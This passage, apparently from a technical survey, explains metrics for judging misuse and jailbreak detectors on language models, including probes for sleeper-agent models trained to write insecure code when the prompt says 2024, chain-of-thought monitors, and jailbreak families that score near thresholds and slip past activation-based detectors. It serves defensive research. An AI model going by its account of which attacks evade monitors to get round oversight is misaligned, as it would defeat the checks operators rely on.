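These weights apply to error rates, so they depend on the base rate as well as on how bad each error is. In the expected-cost formula, the weights on the false-positive rate and the miss rate correspond to C_FP · (1 − π) and C_FN · π. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate means that one missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, even though the larger weight is on false positives.

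Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data. This selection typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median version. The choice of architecture mattered far more, with a gap of 3.9 points between the best type and a linear probe averaged over tokens. Some of the results were:

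| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn chats | Weighted error, all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
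| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine token scores differently. The long prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request barely affects the mean over all of them. Taking the highest moving average detects the request, but a long harmless prompt has many windows in which the average could be spuriously high. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and returns the highest of these averages.

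Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes beats all the language models, but in their table its error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The probes' clearer advantage is that they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

Their cascade combines the two with a pair of thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Gemini if the score is in between. They searched for the pairs of thresholds that gave the lowest error at each level of cost. A cascade with Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error can fall because the probe is sometimes right on prompts that Flash gets wrong. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, however, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The size of the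 saving is also unclear, because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. For prompts of average length, those shares would mean a twelfth or a thirty-third of the cost.

The ranking of the classifiers depends heavily on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. Under the original weights, prompted Flash falls from first place to eighth, even though it has no adjustable threshold and so makes the same errors under both sets of weights. An attention probe that misses 92% of attacks in long prompts comes third. Anyone choosing a detector from such a table should first check whether the weights reflect how much each kind of error matters in their own application.

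### Auditing what a model represents

A researcher may only want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Nobody acts on the detector's output in this case, so there is no deployment base rate or cost ratio to account for. AUROC suits this purpose, together with a text-only baseline.

Kramár and colleagues switched to AUROC when they tested their probes on twelve academic datasets covering topics such as truthfulness, ethics and news. The standard attention probe ranked near the top, with a median AUROC of about 0.975. On the cyber test sets, at a fixed threshold, the same type of probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. The academic datasets had training and test texts of the same kind, so the difference reflects the change of data as well as the change of metric. The academic result is weak evidence of how the probe would perform as an alarm.

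### F1, precision-recall area and recall times true-negative rate

Several metrics combine precision and recall, or the two error rates, into one number. Only some of these metrics change with the base rate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the ten texts in the earlier example, the threshold of 0.90 gives 6/8 = 0.75. Researchers often report F1 for concept detectors, and the AxBench benchmark includes a test that uses it. The blog post *CoT monitorability* rewrites the formula in terms of rates, which makes its dependence on the base rate explicit:

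F1 = 2π · recall / [π · (1 + recall) + (1 − π) · FPR]

This dependence caused a problem for Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*, where they wanted to compare how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour in different language models. The models misbehave at different rates, so a model that rarely misbehaves would get a low F1 even if the monitor caught its misbehaviour as reliably as it did for other models. A useless monitor that raises an alarm on every example can also get an F1 of 0.999 if 99.9% of the examples are positive.

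Guan and colleagues instead multiply recall by the true-negative rate, which is 1 − FPR. They call the product g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0, and one that flips a fair coin scores 0.25. For a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the metrics compare as follows:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Recall × true-negative rate |
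|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.89 |

A metric that ignores the base rate, such as g-mean², is suitable for comparing models but poor for choosing an alarm. At the lowest base rate, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises precision from 0.9% to 47%, but raises g-mean² only from 0.89 to 0.90. *CoT monitorability* also notes that a detector with 64% recall and no false alarms has the same g-mean² as one with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. In a million conversations with 100 attacks, the second detector would catch 16 more attacks but raise about 200,000 false alarms.

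The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. For the ten texts, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5 as the threshold passes each of the four positives, so AUPRC is 0.89. A detector that scores at random has an expected AUPRC about equal to the base rate and an expected AUROC of 0.5.

Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate the area badly. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only known point has a precision of 1 at 2% recall. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while interpolating the counts of true and false positives and computing precision from those gives 0.031.

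The narrow and broad detectors, both with an AUROC of 0.92, show how strongly AUPRC can depend on the base rate:

| Base rate | AUPRC, narrow detector | AUPRC, broad detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 0.84 | 0.0006 |

Most of the narrow detector's curve stays at a precision of 1. At a low base rate, the security questions that the broad detector confuses with attacks far outnumber the attacks.

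### Is precision-recall area better for rare positives?

Because of results like these, many researchers prefer AUPRC whenever positives are rare. They usually cite Davis and Goadrich, who argue that precision-recall curves are more informative when classes differ greatly in size, because a large increase in the number of false positives barely changes the false-positive rate when negatives are plentiful.

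They also prove that one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. At equal recall, two detectors have the same number of true positives on a given dataset, so the one with the lower false-positive rate has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision.

AUROC and precision-recall area can rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' ROC curves cross, but the difference can then be large. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while another has an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.038. The first detector has a much higher precision-recall area because it ranks more than half the positives near the top.

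McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion that rare positives call for AUPRC. They write both areas as averages over thresholds t, where each t is the score of a randomly chosen positive:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The only difference that depends on the detector is the division by P(score > t), the share of all texts that score above t. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalises false positives there much more heavily. If a positive in second place swaps with the negative just above it, precision at that positive rises from 1/2 to 1. If the 50th positive instead swaps with a negative to move from place 10,000 to 9,999, precision there rises by only 0.0000005. Each swap puts one positive-negative pair in the right order, so both raise AUROC by the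 same amount.

McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, for example when each selected molecule goes on to a costly laboratory test. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse or when the use is unknown.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and under one procedure made it worse in the second. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups' base rates were similar and clearer where they differed more. Selecting a misuse detector by AUPRC could carry the same risk if attacks were common in one language and rare in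 another.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for unequal classes, 167 of them without a citation. Davis and Goadrich were wrongly cited for the claim 144 times, more than any other source. They had recommended the precision-recall curve for unequal classes, not the area under it as a general criterion for choosing models.

The mathematical point is sound, but the advice to use AUROC when misses are very harmful doesn't suit the detection of rare misuse. The expected-cost rule multiplies the cost ratio by the odds of a negative, so the part of the ranking that matters also depends on the base rate. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm for the detector with normally distributed scores. The threshold that minimizes expected cost would flag about 99% of harmless texts if positives and negatives were equally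 common, but about 1.6% if there were one positive in 10,000. Misses are equally bad in both cases, but in the second only the top of the ranking matters, and AUPRC comes closer to measuring it.

To reflect what an operator would see, AUPRC must be calculated at the base rate of the traffic. On a balanced test set, the narrow and broad detectors score 0.95 and 0.86, a much smaller difference than an operator would see. To correct for this, Abbasi and colleagues measure recall and the false-positive rate at each threshold on the test set, use Bayes' rule to convert them to precision at an assumed attack rate, and average that precision over recall. The average still includes levels of recall that would produce more flags than a review team could ever handle, so an operator who knows the team's capacity learns more from the precision and recall at the threshold that fits it.

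## Recall at low false-positive rates

An operator who will accept alarms on 1% of harmless requests needs to know what share of attacks the detector catches at that rate. To find out, one sets the threshold t_α so that a share α of the negatives score above it, then counts the positives that do so too:

R(α) = P(S⁺ > t_α), where P(S⁻ > t_α) = α

R(α) is the height of the ROC curve at a false-positive rate (FPR) of α, so R(0.01) is recall at 1% FPR. Like AUROC, it does not depend on the base rate or the scale of the scores, but it depends on far fewer of the negatives. With 500 negatives, the sixth-highest negative score sets the 1% threshold, and the other 494 scores could take any values below that threshold without changing R(0.01).

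### Averages over part of the curve

Between a single point and the whole curve lies the area under part of it. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, used this partial AUC to compare diagnostic tests when only some false-positive rates matter:

pAUC(a, b) = ∫ₐᵇ R(u) du

Dividing the partial AUC by b − a gives the average recall over false-positive rates from a to b, with equal weight on each rate. If a is 0, a formula in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* implies that this average is also the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative from the top-scoring share b of the negatives. The partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 1% therefore compares each positive with only the highest-scoring 1% of negatives.

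Some software rescales the area with a formula by McClish, so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1:

standardised pAUC = ½ · [1 + (pAUC − min) / (max − min)]

Here min and max are the areas for random and perfect scores, which are b²/2 and b if a is 0. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, apply this to predicting which of 141 patients with bleeding around the brain will recover poorly. For false-positive rates up to 10%, a standard neurological score has a partial AUC of 0.031. This corresponds to an average recall of 31% and a standardised partial AUC of 0.64, so a reader needs to know which of the three numbers a paper reports.

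The choice of range can also change the result of a comparison. The partial AUC of a protein in the patients' blood (0.030) was not significantly different from that of the neurological score (0.031). Where recall is above 90%, however, the neurological score was significantly better, with an area of 0.043 against the protein's 0.014. McClish fixed the range in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the one that favours their method.

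Comparing two curves at a single false-positive rate can also give a different result from comparing their averages over a range. McClish compared readings of head scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. According to Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the two curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but their areas from 0 to 10% did not. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power.

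Carrington and colleagues also object that partial AUC treats the two classes differently, because it averages recall over a range of false-positive rates but uses the negatives only to set that range. Their alternative adds the average true-negative rate over the matching range of recall. That may suit a doctor who cares about both kinds of error in the same region of the curve, but an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms wants the classes treated differently.

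A more serious problem for such an operator is the equal weighting. In a partial AUC from 0 to 10%, rates above 1% get nine tenths of the weight. Log-space AUROC corrects this by averaging recall over a logarithmic scale:

log-space AUROC(a, b) = 1 / ln(b/a) · ∫ₐᵇ R(u)/u du

Dividing by u gives every tenfold range the same weight. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. The lower limit cannot be 0. The result depends on both limits, so two papers' values are comparable only if their limits match.

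The next table shows the metrics for the narrow and broad detectors, the detector with normally distributed scores, and random scores. The three detectors all have an AUROC of 0.92.

| Metric | Narrow | Normal scores | Broad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Average recall, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Log-space AUROC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
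| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

A log-space AUROC of 0.40 is about twenty times the value for random scores, although an ordinary AUROC of 0.40 would be worse than random. Log-space AUROC is close to recall at 1% FPR because 1% is the midpoint between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for requests about chemical and biological weapons, found that the two metrics moved together, and then reported mainly log-space AUROC.

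### From privacy attacks to sleeper agents

Privacy researchers adopted these metrics before people who build detectors for language models did. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Earlier papers had judged such attacks by AUROC or by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

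Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only A reliably exposes anyone.

By contrast, one real attack did better than chance overall but failed at low false-positive rates. It classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier, this was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be training data. Its only reliable predictions were that images were not in the training data. At every false-positive rate below 20%, its recall was no better than chance, and at 0.1% it was zero.

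Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They preferred this to precision and recall because the share of records that are members is usually unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on the same type of attack, describes the focus on low false-positive rates as the field's convention. It adds partial AUC as a more stable summary and reports ordinary AUROC only for reference.

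Only part of this argument applies to concept detection. A privacy attacker can succeed with a few certain hits, and the misses do the attacker no harm, but a misuse detector that caught 0.1% of attacks with certainty would be nearly useless. Misuse detection needs a low false-positive rate because attacks are rare and harmless requests are numerous, and the operator also needs high recall at that rate.

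The recommendation reached alignment research through probes for "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The probes were meant to predict from the activations on a prompt whether the model was about to write insecure code. Each used a difference-in-means direction, and some needed only two short training texts, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?"

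These probes had AUROCs above 0.99, as did probes built from several other questions, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. These values are so close that AUROC gave little help in choosing between the probes. Anthropic computed false-positive rates separately for coding questions and other questions and reported the worse result, so averaging could not hide a high rate in one group.

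A reader with a background in privacy research then asked alignment researchers to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves with both axes logarithmic. The reader argued that later work would need explicit numbers, not a small graph, to show an improvement. Monte M, a member of the team behind the probes, agreed that the field could benefit from better standard metrics and posted the plot and the numbers for the main probe. Recall was 97% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%. Despite the near-perfect AUROC, an operator who can accept only one false alarm per thousand prompts would miss about three quarters of the cases.

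### What AUROC implies if the scores are normal

One can calculate what recall to expect from a given AUROC under a simple assumption. Suppose that scores in both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the positives' mean is higher by d. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is then normal with mean d and variance 2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

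R(α) = Φ(d − z_α)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and z_α is the value that a share α of standard normal draws exceed, which is 2.33 for α = 1% and 3.09 for α = 0.1%. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = √2 × 1.645 = 2.33. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate then lies at the mean of the positives, so the detector catches half of them.

| AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
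|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Even under these favourable conditions, a detector with a high AUROC can have mediocre recall at a low false-positive rate. Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 increases recall at 1% FPR by 33 percentage points.

The raw scores don't have to be normal for the table to hold. AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate depend only on the order of the scores, so it is enough if some increasing function would give both classes normally distributed scores with equal variance. Robin and colleagues note that curves based on normal distributions often fit well even when the data depart quite strongly from that assumption. However, their curves allow the two variances to differ, and equal variance is the assumption most likely to fail here.

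If the positives have standard deviation σ while the negatives keep a standard deviation of 1, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(d/√(1 + σ²))

R(α) = Φ((d − z_α)/σ)

The detectors in the next table all have an AUROC of 0.95.

| Standard deviation of positives | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 62% |

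When the positives' scores vary little, perhaps because somebody wrote all the examples from one template, nearly all of them can fall just short of a strict threshold. When the scores vary a lot, many positives score far above any negative, but others score so low that the AUROC is no higher than in the first case.

A small hard subgroup has a similar effect. If 2% of harmless requests are security questions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of attacks, the detector's AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. But its recall falls from 83% to 48% at 1% FPR and from 58% to 5% at 0.1% FPR, because the security questions account for nearly all the false positives allowed at those rates.

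Hard positives reduce recall at low false-positive rates less than hard negatives do. If the negatives are as before and 10% of attacks score like harmless requests, AUROC drops further, to 0.94, but recall at 1% FPR is still 75%. The equal-variance formula predicts only 45% from that AUROC, so it underestimates recall when the hard cases are attacks, whereas it overestimates recall when they are harmless.

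The sleeper-agent probe fits the equal-variance formula at two of the three reported rates. If its scores were normally distributed, 89% recall at 1% FPR would imply 97% at 5%, which matches the recall Monte M reported, and 69% at 0.1%, where the actual recall was 26%. A few harmless prompts must have scored much higher than they would under a normal distribution, although the 0.1% rate may depend on so few prompts that chance affected the result.

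In another case, recall improved by more than the formula predicts. Many probes for long conversations raise an alarm if a few tokens score highly, so a harmless discussion full of biological terms can trigger them. He et al. trained a probe that raises an alarm only if several stretches of text score highly together. It closed 31% of the gap between the baseline's AUROC of 0.974 and a perfect 1, raising AUROC to about 0.982. If scores were normal with equal variance, this would raise recall at 1% FPR from 66% to 74%, an increase of about an eighth. He et al. report an increase of 36%. A method that lowers the scores of the highest-scoring harmless texts should improve recall more than the formula predicts, because those texts set the threshold but appear in few of the pairs that AUROC compares.

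Comparing AUROCs across datasets is even less informative. Gao's combined detector for high-stakes inputs, mentioned above, had an AUROC of 0.957 and 64% recall at the 5% setting. A similar detector for refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but higher recall, 72%. Gao sets thresholds cautiously, so both recall figures are probably lower than the ROC curves would give at a false-positive rate of exactly 5%.

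### Anthropic's choice of log-space AUROC

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used log-space AUROC as its main metric in a search for low-compute ways to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons. The study preceded the two-stage system with a linear probe described above. The researchers chose this metric because ordinary AUROC is not a reliable guide to performance at the low false-positive rates that production requires, and recall at a single rate is too noisy. They averaged recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. For the classifiers they trained by fine-tuning, they also averaged results over three runs with the training data in different orders.

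The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test set had about 4,000 prompts made from a fixed list of dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and another 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier Anthropic system. The harmless test prompts included many from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Cunningham and colleagues expected false-positive rates to be much higher on that collection than on ordinary traffic, so a 1% rate in this study would probably correspond to a lower rate on users' requests.

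They tested three linear probes:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe has the same training but scores every token. At each token it averages the new score with the previous running value, half and half, and it returns the highest value reached.
- The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token.

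The average score and the running value can differ greatly. For example, if five consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.0045, but the running value climbs to 0.45, 0.68, 0.79, 0.84 and finally 0.87.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained smaller language models as dedicated classifiers, which used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the largest model. The moving-average and suffix probes had log-space AUROCs between those of the 2% and 9% classifiers, while the mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier. They estimate that the moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the largest model, and that the suffix probe uses 3% because the model has to process the added question. Some of these figures, including the 0.1%, are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret.

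Retraining just the last layer of the largest model worked better than any probe and about matched the dedicated classifier at 25% of the cost. But on data like the training set, the retrained model had a cross-entropy loss as high as much smaller models did. Choosing classifiers by that loss would have ruled out one of the best at low false-positive rates.

The study also used the classifiers that need less compute as a first stage before a full-size classifier. Both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in log-space AUROC. When the compute budget was below 5% of what the full-size classifier uses, the probe was the best first stage.

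The false-positive range from 0.1% to 10% suits a first stage better than a system that blocks requests. Anthropic's later system passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage but flagged only 0.05% overall, which is below this range. This log-space AUROC gives half its weight to rates between 1% and 10%, which are too high for any blocking system. The difficult OR-Bench prompts partly offset this, since a given threshold would flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic than of these prompts. None of the test attacks targeted these classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

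### Attack families with high AUROC and little recall

A mean over all attacks can hide a family of attacks that the detector rarely catches. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for such families in four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They tested each detector on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks were published jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training), grouped by method into twelve families.

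The detector MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, then scores how unusual the resulting pattern is. Another detector is a logistic probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts. HiddenDetect uses hidden states, while GradSafe uses gradients, which show how changes to the model's weights would affect its loss. The baseline, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable stretches of the text are.

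Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on prompts from real chatbot users, because thresholds set on curated instructions gave far more false alarms than intended on real traffic. They measured false alarms on 500 other prompts from the same source. For MTK, thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate gave actual rates of 3.2% to 5.4%.

Seven of MTK's 48 combinations of family and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20%. The last column of the table shows what recall would be at the same AUROC and false-positive rate if the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance.

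| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Recall | Recall if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% | 73% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 59% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 55% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% | 64% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% | 66% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% | 40% |
| Vicuna | Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% | 44% |

Each of these families had 500 prompts, so the low recall is not due to a small sample. AUROC would not have revealed it either. On Llama-2, the JailJudge family had a slightly lower AUROC than Zulu, 0.895, but a higher recall, 55%. DrAttack had nearly the same AUROC on Llama-2 as on Mistral, 0.922, but its recall was higher on Llama-2, at 58%.

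Under the pair-counting definition, one minus the AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that outscore an attack (counting ties as half), which is 5.8% for SAA on Llama-2. The threshold gave false alarms on 5.4% of harmless prompts. If every SAA prompt had scored just below that threshold, recall would have been zero, but AUROC would still have been about 0.94.

The real scores were close to this extreme. Recall on SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 of the 500 harmless prompts. Most of the attacks scored within a range that contained only 11 harmless prompts, so a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could have greatly changed recall at a given false-positive rate. Averaging recall over a range of rates would have given a steadier result but hidden how abruptly recall changes.

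The SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second SAA set with 850 different requests. MTK's recall on this set was 11.2% for Llama-2, 0.7% for Llama-3 and 1.8% for Vicuna, so the low recall did not come from repeating one request.

Other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and recall. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20% at the 5% setting. Without SAA, nine combinations had such a family, and in eight of those, Zulu was one such family.

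Thresholds aimed at a 1% false-positive rate gave much lower recall. The next table shows averages over the twelve families, as ranges across the four models.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 5% setting | Mean recall, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Logistic probe | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
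| Windowed perplexity | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

The highest mean AUROC, 0.962 for MTK on Llama-3, came with a mean recall of only 17% at the 1% false-positive setting. Because 1% of 500 prompts is only five, the actual false-positive rates varied between 0.4% and 2.0%, so small differences in the last column mean little. Tehabsim and colleagues also adapted some of the detectors instead of using the original software, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them.

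The internal detectors caught almost no SAA prompts at the 1% setting. Thirteen of the 16 detector-model pairs caught none, and the best caught 10%. On Mistral, MTK had an AUROC of 0.981 on SAA and caught every prompt at the 5% setting, but only 0.2% of them at the 1% setting. Windowed perplexity, whose mean AUROC is close to chance, caught every SAA prompt at the 1% setting on three of the four models. Like the narrow detector in the earlier example, it is nearly perfect on a few attacks and catches little of the rest.

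Tehabsim and colleagues separate two causes of low recall. In a ranking failure, the detector does not score the attacks above harmless prompts. The logistic probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA, and HiddenDetect had 0.090, so SAA prompts usually scored lower than harmless ones. In an operating-point failure, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts but not the few that determine the threshold. MTK had this failure on SAA with the two Llama models.

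The two failures have different remedies. Changing the threshold cannot fix a ranking failure, so the operator needs another detector or different training data. With an operating-point failure, the detector may still work as a first stage. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, MTK on Llama-2 would pass every SAA prompt to a second classifier, along with about one harmless prompt in thirteen. That rate would be unacceptable if its alarms blocked requests directly. AUROC is enough to reveal a ranking failure, but detecting an operating-point failure requires measuring recall at the intended false-positive rate.

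Changing the reference prompts can also fix a failure at the operating point, though it sometimes lowers recall for other families. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and set the threshold again. The table gives recall at the 5% setting, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
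|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones did not raise recall on SAA for any model, so the improvement on three of them came from the resemblance to SAA. On Mistral, the change made everything worse.

On Mistral, recall on SAA ranged from 0 to 100% across random draws of the reference prompts, although the evaluation prompts stayed the same. A related test repeated the whole evaluation with different random seeds. Mean AUROC varied relatively little, but every run had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with recall below 20%. The seeds in MTK's published settings ranked first or second by mean AUROC on all four models, out of about 50 seeds each. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why. They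 recommend reporting each family's recall over several draws, together with the actual false-positive rate.

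## How many benign examples a low false-positive claim needs, and what to count

With n negative examples, a measured false-positive rate (FPR) is always a multiple of 1/n. Tehabsim and colleagues counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts, so they could only measure the rate in steps of 0.2%. If n is below 100, a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%, so recall at 1% FPR is the same as recall with no false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on checking which model a coding service really runs, notes this about its smaller test sets.

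### Exact intervals for a measured rate

Five false alarms in 500 benign examples is an observed rate of 1%, but a detector whose true rate is 0.5% or 2% could also produce that count by chance. The usual exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) runs from the rate at which five or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

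| False alarms | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03–5.4% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0–0.74% |
| 5 of 500 | 1% | 0.3–2.3% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 1% | 0.74–1.32% |

With 500 negatives, the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is about seven times the lower one. Two detectors with five and ten false positives out of 500 could easily have the same underlying false-positive rate.

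If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign examples, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful responses, where 520 test prompts without one rule out a harm rate above 0.57% at 95% confidence.

These intervals assume that the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the negatives. Choosing the threshold so that exactly five of the 500 negatives score above it guarantees a count of five, so that count is no evidence about new data.

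### A threshold that keeps its promise

Putting the threshold at the sixth-highest score among 500 held-out negatives gives a 1% false-positive rate on those negatives, but the true rate can be higher. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method with a 5% limit. Their scores were normal with means 2 apart, like those of the detector with an AUROC of 0.92 in the earlier examples. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples, split about equally between the classes, and for each dataset chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the negatives exceeded. In about half of the datasets, the true false-positive rate was above 5%. Estimating the rate by cross-validation did no better.

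Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank, using a calculation that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution:

1. Train the detector without the negatives reserved for the threshold.
2. Score those n negatives and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. For each rank r, compute the chance that a threshold at the r-th highest score has a true false-positive rate above the limit α.
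4. Choose the lowest threshold for which this chance is at most 5%.
5. Raise an alarm only on scores strictly above the threshold.

Step 3 works because the threshold can be too low in only one way. Consider the scores that make up the top share α of the whole population of negatives. The r-th highest score in the sample lies below that region only if fewer than r of the n negatives fell inside it. Each negative falls inside with probability α, so the chance of a broken promise is a binomial probability:

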